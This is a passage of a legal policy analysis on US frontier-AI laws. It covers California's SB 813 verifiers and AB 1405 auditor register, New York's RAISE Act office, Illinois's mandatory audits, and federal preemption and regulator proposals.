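The March 2025 version of the bill would have given private bodies power over other people's rights. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious faults in a certified driving system but puts the vehicles on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. Under that version, the pedestrian's family could not have recovered damages from either the company or the system's developer.

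Public control over these bodies was weak. The Attorney General could not modify an applicant's plan for assessing risk and had to designate at least one body, apparently even if no applicant was good enough. Each applicant would have to audit its own independence from the AI industry. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, estimated that only a handful of entities could qualify and named itself as one.

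McNerney then agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that an injured person could rebut with evidence. The presumption would have protected only developers, so the driving company in the committee's example would have had to defend its own conduct. The Attorney General would also have written conflict-of-interest rules, including a requirement that certifiers disclose their directors, donors and income from certification. These amendments would have returned some power to the courts, and certifiers would no longer have been the only judges of their own independence.

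The January 2026 version moved the power to designate verifiers to a new commission and dropped the presumption. A verifier could still certify a model, but the certificate gave the developer no special protection in a lawsuit. TechNet, a trade group, objected that the scheme "lacks clear incentives" (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 813*, 2026). British publishers have similarly lacked reasons to join IMPRESS since Parliament repealed the costs rule. According to the Senate analysis, verifiers could also adopt regulations, but the official summary assigns that power to the commission, which is much more plausible for a public rule-making power.

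In June the commission became responsible for writing the safety standards, which verifiers would only have applied. A public body would therefore have made the main policy choices, but the Governor was to appoint five of its seven members, two of them from businesses that develop or deploy AI. Encode, an advocacy group, asked that the Legislature make some of the appointments. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee then received one each, which left the Governor with four. This would have made the commission slightly more independent of the Governor, but the industry kept its two seats.

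Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and its standards. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, welcomed the removal in a letter but still opposed the bill. The Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and Newsom signed it on 9 September.

### What a designated verifier can do

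SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The Government Operations Agency, whose secretary the Governor appoints, has until 1 January 2028 to develop its criteria for verifiers. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and does not depend on the companies it assesses for its operations or management. The agency must also write procedures for ending a verifier's designation, for instance after a misleading application or a lapse in cybersecurity.

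Developers do not have to hire a verifier, and a verifier that finds a danger cannot order the developer to address it. Each verifier must report every year to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and on relevant changes in its governance and funding, but it does not have to include its findings about any model.

The only effect in court comes from a provision on lawsuits over harm, under which an audit "performed in accordance with a standard identified under this chapter" is relevant but not decisive. A developer could use a clean audit as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury could still find that the developer did not take reasonable care.

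The Business Software Alliance complained, correctly, that the Act does not explain how anyone identifies a standard for this purpose. The agency must convene working groups to help identify standards, but the Act does not specify who makes the final choice or by what procedure. The Alliance also feared that companies would buy audits defensively, and asked for a clause under which the absence of an audit could not by itself prove negligence. The Act provides only that failing to follow a standard does not by itself create liability. A plaintiff could therefore still argue that a careful company would have had its model checked, which seems a fair argument to put to a jury.

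The signed Act also does not mention regulations, although the January version of SB 813 let the commission adopt them. This could leave the agency's criteria for designation open to challenge. California's Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency to give public notice and invite comments before it adopts a rule of general application, and courts can refuse to apply a rule that skipped those steps. An auditor that the agency turned down could argue that the criteria were a rule that required notice and comment. The California Chamber of Commerce had raised the same concern about the commission's standards. The agency would be safer following those steps from the start.

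### The register of auditors

On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1405, a companion law by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It requires the agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. SB 813 uses that term for audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses it the same way, a verifier that only tests how dangerous a model is may not have to register.

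An organisation that loses its designation under SB 813 can keep working without the title, but an auditor removed from the register must stop conducting covered audits. FINRA's expulsions have a similar effect on brokers. In California, however, a state agency makes the decision, so an auditor would have no reason to object that a private body holds this power.

Registered auditors may not seek or accept a job with a client while they are taking part in its audit. They also may not audit a company if they have a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. The agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the register, and refer the case to the Attorney General. Members of the public can report misconduct, and auditors may not retaliate against whistleblowers on their own staff.

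The original bill would have barred auditors from joining a client within 12 months of completing an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the 12 months before the audit. Under the final version, an auditor could apparently accept a job with the developer the day after signing a favourable report, as long as they had not discussed the job earlier. The general rule on impaired objectivity may catch some of these cases, but a fixed period is easier to enforce because the agency does not have to prove what anyone was thinking. Federal law sets such a period for company audits. An accounting firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year.

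Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the requirements if they meet certain conditions. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. This arrangement keeps accountants from having to follow two sets of ethics rules, although the accountancy board may know little about AI.

Registration fees go into a dedicated fund, but the agency can spend the money only when the Legislature appropriates it. The agency estimated that a July 2025 version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Few organisations audit AI, so fees alone may not cover that cost.

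### California's own delegation cases

The Fifth and Sixth Circuits reviewed a power that Congress had given to the horseracing authority, but California's courts have their own rule for powers that the state Legislature or a city delegates. The leading case is *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968). Supporters of firefighters in Alhambra, a city near Los Angeles, had proposed an ordinance guaranteeing the firefighters at least the average pay of those employed by the city and the county of Los Angeles. The city council refused to adopt the ordinance or put it to the voters, arguing that it would let outsiders set their pay.

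The California Supreme Court rejected that argument. It held that a legislature must resolve the fundamental issues itself and provide an effective way to ensure that others carry out its policy. Here the policy was wage parity with Los Angeles, which Alhambra's voters would have chosen. Los Angeles's incentives provided the safeguard, because the city had to pay these wages to its own firefighters and had no reason to make them excessive.

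Three years later, in *Bayside Timber Co. v. Board of Supervisors*, a state appeals court struck down a law that let timber owners and operators write the rules for logging. The law lacked adequate standards and safeguards, and the people writing the rules had a financial interest in them. But private involvement alone does not invalidate a law. In *Gerawan Farming v. Agricultural Labor Relations Board* (2017), the state Supreme Court upheld a law under which a private mediator can set the terms of a farm's first contract with a union. The statute listed factors for the mediator to consider, and both a public board and the courts could review the result.

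The first AI version of SB 813 would have been open to challenge under these cases. It required the Attorney General to look for "acceptable mitigation of risk" but let each private body define that standard, and the Attorney General could not change the definition. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy and two other groups objected that the bill delegated these decisions to private entities with too little direction. The incentives were also worse than in *Kugler*, where Los Angeles had to pay the wages it set. A certifier would have collected a fee for each certificate and left the victims of any accident to bear the losses.

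The state could have replied that certifiers, unlike the timber owners, had to be independent of the industry, and that it could revoke their designations. A judge might have accepted this argument, especially after the bill gave the Attorney General power to set minimum requirements and conflict-of-interest rules.

The signed law is much safer from legal challenge because it delegates so little authority. A public agency chooses the verifiers, a developer can ignore them, and a court decides how much weight an audit deserves. The working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies, but they only advise the agency. Delegation would become an issue again if the Legislature later required every developer to pass a verifier's assessment before releasing a model. The Legislature would then need to define an acceptable level of risk in the statute and let the agency review a verifier's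 refusal to pass a model.

### Who chooses and pays the verifier

Under SB 813, the developer chooses and pays its verifier. The Act allows payment at "reasonable market rates" and forbids any fee that depends on the result. That rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but the verifier still has reason to want the developer to rehire it, and one that fails several models may lose business from other developers. The Senate Judiciary Committee warned in 2025 that private certifiers competing for business could start "a race to the bottom". The agency can end a lax verifier's designation, but it may never learn that the verifier is lax, because the annual reports need not include any findings.

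A policy framework that Anthropic released in June 2026, which the Assembly committee quoted, recommends government or pooled funding so that evaluators do not depend financially on any one developer. Another option is for a public body to assign the auditor.

There is good evidence for combining independent payment with repeat checks. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had hired and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central pool and knew that other inspectors might repeat their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it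 doesn't show how much the source of payment mattered by itself. Measuring smoke a second time is also easier than repeating a judgement about whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon.

Defenders of the present arrangement can point to practical problems with these remedies. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and random assignment might send a cybersecurity firm to assess biological risks. Developers also have to give an evaluator access to valuable secrets, so they want one they trust. A pool needs someone to collect and distribute the money, and whoever does that gains influence over every evaluator. Finally, when Congress responded to the accounting scandals in 2002, it had a public board inspect financial auditors' work but let American companies keep paying their own auditors, as they still do.

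These objections are probably decisive for a voluntary scheme, because a developer that is assigned a verifier it does not want can go without one, and the state would then lose even a friendly audit. If the audit is compulsory, as it will be in Illinois from 2028, the developer cannot refuse it, and the case for pooled money and assigned auditors is much stronger. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that she expects California's laws to be a first step towards "more required or expected audits". OpenAI said it would prefer independent assessments to be compulsory at the federal level.

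In the meantime, California could recheck a sample of audits, which would work no matter who chooses the auditor. SB 813 would need an amendment first, because it doesn't give the agency the right to see a verifier's working papers or the model the verifier tested.

### Compelled reports and free speech

A developer challenging SB 53 itself might argue that the reports the law requires are compelled speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. Courts are more willing to accept a duty to publish plain facts about a product than a duty to express an opinion.

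The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied this distinction in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A 2022 state law required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined and moderated content such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they made a company reveal its position on politically contested questions. The court applied strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce those provisions.

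*NetChoice v. Bonta*, which the same court decided in August 2024, the month before *X Corp.*, may be more useful to an AI developer. The court kept in place an injunction against a rule that required online services to assess and report on whether their designs could expose children to harmful content. Like that rule, SB 53 requires companies to write about risk.

California has so far prevailed in the most closely related AI case. In December 2025, xAI challenged AB 2013, a separate California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI argued that the law compelled it to speak and took its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026, a federal district judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued. He found xAI's account of its trade secrets too abstract and reasoned that the law did not require the company to give its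 opinion of the datasets. The ruling was interim and does not bind other judges.

No free-speech suit against SB 53 has been reported. If one is filed, the incident reports should be the easiest part to defend, because they mostly record what happened and when. Most of a model report is also factual, such as the release date and the intended uses. The framework is more open to challenge, because in it a large developer must explain how it decides whether a capability is catastrophically dangerous. A company that considers such fears exaggerated could argue that the state is forcing it to debate the issue on the state's terms.

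California's best answer is that the framework concerns the company's own engineering and security, not which opinions its users may express. The company also sets its own thresholds, so it can say openly that it thinks the danger is small. A court would probably find this much less intrusive than the social media reports. If it applied strict scrutiny anyway, preventing mass casualties would surely count as a compelling interest. But the state would have to explain why developers must publish their frameworks instead of filing them confidentially, as they do with the summaries of risks from internal use. If a court struck down the publication duty, the Act's severability clause should keep the incident reporting requirement in force.

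## New York's AI office, Illinois's mandatory audits and federal preemption

California's Office of Emergency Services receives AI incident reports but can write almost no rules about them. New York and Illinois borrowed most of California's definitions for their own laws, but New York also created a specialist office with a general power to make rules, and Illinois also required independent audits. The Trump administration wants to stop states from enforcing AI laws that it considers onerous, so both states may have to defend their power to regulate AI.

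| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Who pays for the overseer | The state | Large developers | Large developers |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Every year from 2028 |
| Overseer's power to make rules | Can recognise equivalent federal rules | General | Can recognise equivalent federal rules |
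| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### An office inside New York's financial regulator

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. She complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

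The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York until it has filed a disclosure statement with the office and paid its share of the costs. The statement must name the company's contacts and anyone who owns at least 5% of the company if it is private, or 50% if it is public.

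After notice and a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file or to correct false information. That is at most $365,000 a year, a small amount for a company with revenue above $500 million. But an unregistered developer would also be operating illegally, and New York's Attorney General can seek injunctions against businesses that persistently break the law. The office cannot fine a developer for reporting an incident late, making a false statement about risk or violating its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue over those violations.

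Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Members of the public can also report incidents. The office must review developers' reports, may pass them to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. But New York uses California's definition of an incident, so its law probably wouldn't have covered the attack on Hugging Face either. The office has slightly more control over the summaries of risks from internal use, because developers need its agreement to submit them on any schedule other than every three months.

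The office reports to the superintendent of financial services. The Act does not specify how long the head of the office serves or who can appoint and dismiss them, but presumably the superintendent will do both. The Governor appoints the superintendent with the state Senate's consent, so the office has little formal independence from the Governor.

The office's independence from industry looks stronger. Developers have no seats in it, and the department sets what they pay. But a handful of companies will cover the whole cost. The Act divides it among them "pro rata" without specifying in proportion to what. If the shares follow revenue, one or two companies could pay most of it. They cannot withhold the money as easily as a publisher can leave IMPRESS, though, because they would have to stop operating in New York.

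### The limits of the office's rules

The office may adopt rules to implement the Act "as needed". It may also consider additional "reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency, such as requiring information about what happened after an incident. Davis Wright Tremaine calls this authority broad, but New York's courts do not always let an agency do everything a broadly worded statute seems to allow.

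The leading case, *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), was about smoking. A statute let the state's Public Health Council make rules on matters affecting public health. Legislators had spent more than a decade failing to agree on a wide smoking ban when the Council imposed one for most indoor public places. The Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, struck it down. It held that the Council had stopped administering the legislature's policy and begun making its own, for four reasons taken together:

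- The Council had weighed health against economic and social interests by itself. It exempted bars, for example, and offered waivers to businesses in financial difficulty.
- It had written a complete code from scratch instead of filling in the details of a policy that the legislature had chosen.
- The legislature had repeatedly tried and failed to reach agreement on the same question.
- The Council had not needed any special expertise in health to design the rules.

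The court has since treated these as overlapping considerations rather than a checklist. It relied on them in 2014 to strike down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks. In 2018 it upheld the city's flu vaccine requirement for young children in childcare, partly because legislators had already given the city's health board power over vaccination.

The AI office could safely require a developer to file a second report within 30 days of an incident, explaining the cause and the repairs. The legislature already requires developers to report incidents, and it specifically mentioned information about the aftermath. The office would choose only the deadline and the contents, and deciding which technical details are useful takes expertise. A developer might object to the cost, but almost every reporting rule imposes some cost on developers.

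A rule requiring every large developer to hire an independent auditor would probably exceed the office's power. Advocates pushed for compulsory audits in New York, but the final law does not require them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. To write such a rule, the office would have to decide who qualifies as an auditor, how much access to trade secrets the auditor gets and whether the benefit justifies the expense. Under *Boreali*, trade-offs of that sort are for legislators to make.

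The office could reply, with some merit, that audits improve transparency, that it has technical staff, and that the RAISE Act gives it far more guidance than the health council had. But the Act refers to additional reporting and publication, and an audit is an inspection. The office would have a much better chance of defending a rule that required developers to publish any audit they had chosen to commission.

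### The Illinois audit

Illinois avoided that problem by requiring audits in the statute itself. SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first counts as a large developer. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The developer chooses the auditor, which needs no licence or state approval. The Act does not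 define "financial interest". An ordinary audit fee cannot count, since the Act allows one, but it is less clear whether a large consulting contract between the two would.

The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the section of the Act on frameworks and model reports. Because that section requires a developer to follow its own framework, the auditor must compare the company's conduct with its promises. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of compliance have real authority. The Act does not require the auditor to test any model or judge whether the promises were good, so a company that follows a lax framework can pass.

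The audit does not directly cover incident reports, which come under a different section. An auditor might still discover an unreported incident, since every framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents.

The developer must let the auditor see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. But the developer can require the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises, forbid copying and restrict note-taking. These precautions make sense for research that could help someone build a biological weapon. If a developer also used them for routine records, the auditor could struggle to document its findings, let alone defend them in court later.

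Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The redacted copy also goes to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Both can request access to the report, but the Act lets the developer keep its redactions when they do. The developer may redact only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law, and it must generally explain each redaction. Another provision exempts any unredacted copy in the state's possession from public records requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some. Officials might get them through a subpoena or a lawsuit.

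### What a bad report leads to

A developer breaks the law if it does not have an audit done or does not follow its own framework, but the Act contains no penalty for failing an audit. Suppose a company promised to test whether each new model could help with cyberattacks, and the auditor finds that it skipped two models. The auditor must describe these deviations and can recommend improvements. The Attorney General can then sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but must prove the breach in court. If the company publicly claimed to be following its framework, the Attorney General could also allege a false statement.

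The auditor therefore supplies evidence and leaves the decisions to public officials. It cannot fine a developer, order a change or delay a release, and neither the Attorney General nor a judge has to accept its findings. Courts have objected to private bodies that expel firms or punish people before an official has reviewed the decision, but an Illinois auditor does neither. Its legal right to see confidential files looks a little like the horseracing authority's power to search barns, but the developer picks the auditor and sets the security conditions, and the auditor cannot force entry.

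The Act gives private bodies more influence through auditing standards. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing that phrase refers to an established body of rules, but AI safety has nothing comparable yet. MultiState points out that the 2028 start date leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. If an industry group writes the standards in that time, it will in effect decide how thorough a compulsory audit must be. The emergency management agency has no general power to write rules, so it could not replace a weak standard with its own. A court could still hold that the standard was not "generally accepted", at least if auditors disagreed about it.

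No public body inspects the auditors either, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for auditors of listed companies, and the Act gives the agency no right to see the auditors' working papers. This lack of oversight would matter more if a developer needed a clean audit report before releasing a model, but audits currently only produce evidence.

### What an executive order can do

Pritzker said that Congress and the President should have passed a similar law but were "unwilling", according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). President Trump takes almost the opposite view of what the states are doing. His Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), complained of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and set several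 federal agencies to work against it:

- The Attorney General was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, on the grounds that they regulate interstate commerce, conflict with federal regulations or are otherwise unlawful.
- The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" laws, including any that might force developers to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment. States on the list would lose some federal broadband money, as far as federal law allowed.
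- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission was to issue a policy statement on state laws that make models alter truthful answers.

None of this suspended any state law. Federal law preempts, or displaces, state law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which gives priority to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties. An executive order instructs federal officials, and it can bind a state only if a statute or the Constitution gives the President that power.

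The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). An international court had ruled that the United States must reconsider the convictions of several Mexican prisoners because police had not told them of their right to consular help. President George W. Bush directed state courts to comply, and Texas refused. The country had a treaty obligation to obey the ruling, but the justices sided with Texas because neither the treaty nor any statute let the President impose it on the states. Trump's order has less legal support than Bush's did, since Congress has passed no law on frontier AI for him to carry out. The order's text also implies that he cannot preempt state laws alone, since it calls for legislation to do so and requires officials to implement the order "consistent with applicable law".

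An agency's regulation can preempt state law only where Congress has given the agency authority over the subject. The FCC regulates communication by wire and radio. A court would decide, without deferring to the agency, whether that authority covers a developer's safety framework, and would probably find that it does not. In 2019, in *Mozilla v. FCC*, the D.C. Circuit struck down the FCC's blanket ban on state net neutrality rules because the agency could not identify a statute that authorized it. The FTC's policy statement would have even less effect on New York's and Illinois's laws, which do not require developers to change their models' answers.

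Even without preemption, a governor may decide that a reporting law is not worth losing a broadband grant, and a lawsuit over the grant's condition would take time. Under the order, agencies are also to consider withholding other grants unless a state promises not to enforce its AI laws.

### The Justice Department's task force

Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the task force on 9 January 2026. In October her successor, Todd Blanche, merged it into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its staff and open matters, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The new body focuses mainly on criminals and foreign governments that misuse AI. Under its founding memorandum, it also coordinates the civil cases the department itself brings ("affirmative civil litigation"), according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super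 Intelligence Task Force*. The memorandum's list of tasks does not mention state laws, and the merger could leave fewer people working on them.

The department has also supported companies' own lawsuits. In August 2026 it filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the federal government's view, in xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The ban restricts what a product may do, whereas New York and Illinois mainly require developers to report, so a ruling on it might not help much in predicting how either state's law would fare. The interim ruling that left California's training data law in force is a closer comparison.

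Colorado's experience suggests that federal pressure can affect state law without a court judgment, though it is hard to know how much the pressure mattered. The executive order singled out only one state law, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination". Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal in July 2026 used the same law as an example, although the state had already repealed it.

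### The interstate commerce argument

The task force's first ground for suing, that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, does not depend on any federal AI statute. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts have inferred that states may not obstruct that commerce even where Congress has not legislated. This inferred limit, called the dormant Commerce Clause, mainly stops a state from favouring its own businesses over those of other states. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can also strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

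In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), farmers challenged a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. California imports nearly all its pork, so farmers elsewhere would bear most of the cost. They admitted that the law did not favour Californian producers but argued that a state may not control how people do business outside its borders. All nine justices rejected that argument as a general rule. Many state laws affect conduct elsewhere, and a company that sells in a state normally must meet that state's requirements.

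The justices disagreed about *Pike*. Three of the five who voted to dismiss the farmers' case thought judges could not sensibly weigh money against the moral value of treating pigs better. Four of the five thought the farmers had not shown a substantial burden on interstate commerce. The other four justices would have sent the case back for a lower court to do the weighing. A challenge based on *Pike* is therefore still possible but difficult.

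The RAISE Act should survive under *Ross*. It treats developers from Albany and San Francisco alike, and it covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A developer could object that it cannot easily write a separate framework for New Yorkers, so in practice the state regulates its conduct everywhere. The pork farmers in *Ross* made much the same complaint and lost. New York also has a stronger case than California did that its law benefits its own residents, because a dangerous model can harm New Yorkers wherever its developer trained it.

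Conflicting rules would be a more serious problem. In 1959 the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that required curved mudguards on trucks, partly because Arkansas required straight ones and a driver could not satisfy both. The frontier AI laws do not conflict like this. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours satisfies New York, Illinois and California. It may have to fill in three forms and pay two sets of fees, and in Illinois it must also pay for an audit, but these costs are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. If one state required a developer to publish its full test results and another forbade it, the developer would have a strong case.

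### From a federal ceiling to a federal floor

Congress could settle most of this with a statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have preempted state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said in a document that the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, though state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn a minimum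 standard into a maximum.

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations and includes its own audit scheme. Under section 9(b), as Broadband Breakfast describes it, a state could not place "new substantive obligations" on developers to disclose risks, report incidents or undergo outside audits. The New York and Illinois laws deal mainly with these subjects. A company might argue that the clause displaces both laws, and the states might answer that obligations already in force are not "new".

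On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that turns section 9(b) into what she calls "floor preemption". The federal Act would override only state laws that protect the public less than it does. She had not published the full text by the end of the month.

New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports would survive a federal deadline of a week but not one of 24 hours. Other comparisons are less obvious. Illinois publishes a redacted audit report, while a federal law might send the complete report to a regulator in confidence. Either could be more protective, depending on whether the public or the regulator makes better use of the information. Courts would have to decide which rule is more protective, one provision at a time, unless the final text gives that decision to an agency.

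Technology companies have good reason to dislike a federal floor, since it would not give them the single set of rules they want. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), their trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence about three similar laws that apply to a few very large companies.

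New York and Illinois have both already provided for federal rules that overlap with their own. New York's office can let a developer report incidents under an equivalent federal rule instead of the state's, provided the developer sends the state a copy. Illinois would accept compliance with federal rules in place of its whole Act, but only if those rules also require equivalent independent audits. A federal floor could also strengthen the states' position in court, because Congress can authorise state laws that the dormant Commerce Clause would otherwise forbid, although it has to do so in very clear terms.

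The revised bill may lose its bipartisan support. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They could pass the bill in the House alone, but would need a few Republican votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate and many more to override a Trump veto.

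## Plans for a federal regulator of frontier AI in the United States

In 2026, politicians and companies proposed three ways to enforce any federal rules for frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act, the bill at the centre of the dispute over preemption, would rely on federally licensed private auditors. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler propose direct government review in their American AI Security Act. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Google and the head of Google's AI laboratory have backed an industry-funded regulator modelled on FINRA. The table uses Mark Thomas's version of the FINRA model because it is the most detailed.

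| | Licensed auditors | Direct government review | FINRA model (Thomas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of power | A statute lets an official license auditors, who only assess and report | A statute gives the power to an agency | A statute makes membership compulsory and the body's rules binding |
| Public control of the private body | Licence conditions, minimum standards, revocation | No private body to control | A supervising agency approves rules, hears appeals and can enforce the rules itself |
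| Appointment, pay and dismissal | The Commerce Secretary appoints the licensing official; developers hire the auditors | Government appoints and pays; the President can dismiss agency heads | The board chooses and removes its own members, subject to the agency's veto on candidates; a levy on computing pays |
| Reversal | Hearing and court review for emergency orders | Courts, usually after the decision | The body's board, then the agency, then a court |

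### Auditors with a federal licence

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models, in charge of licensing independent verification organisations. The Commerce Secretary would appoint CAISI's director, and the draft would authorise $100 million a year for three years, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. CAISI's current appropriation is $15 million, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

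The bill that followed in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), makes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security responsible for licensing. The Secretary also appoints this official, probably lawfully without Senate confirmation because the Under Secretary would work under the Secretary's supervision. This arrangement also leaves the Under Secretary with little independence from the government.

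The bill sorts developers into three tiers. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish model reports and report incidents. "Large" developers must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year to check that they follow it, much as in Illinois. Only "very large" developers, those with revenue above $5 billion who have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, need a licensed verifier. The June draft would have required any frontier developer with revenue above $500 million to have one.

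The annual auditor checks whether the developer follows its framework, while the verifier judges whether the framework and the developer's precautions are good enough. The verifier reports at least every six months. The Under Secretary and the developer receive each report at the same time, so the developer cannot soften a finding before officials see it.

The standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model could speed up drug discovery but slightly raised the chance of an engineered pandemic, deciding whether the trade was worthwhile would be a political judgement as much as a technical one, and under the bill a private firm would make it first. This is probably lawful as long as the firm only advises, but the bill is not entirely consistent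 on that point. It has verifiers "recommend" corrective action in one place, but elsewhere has licence applicants describe their procedure for "prescribing" it. If the Under Secretary's rules forced developers to do whatever a verifier prescribed, a developer could object that a private firm was regulating it.

The government controls the verifiers tightly. An applicant for a licence must submit its methods, and the Under Secretary must find every element of its plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the methods become obsolete or the verifier loses its independence. The Under Secretary must also revoke it if a model the verifier verified falls short of the standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

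That last rule counters the usual weakness of auditors chosen by their clients. A verifier that keeps quiet to please a developer risks its licence, so it has reason to report every weakness it finds in writing. It may then bury serious warnings among trivial ones. The June draft also shielded verifiers from claims for losses caused by models they had audited, which would have removed another reason to be careful. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for leaving technical standards out of the statute, where they would soon be out of date.

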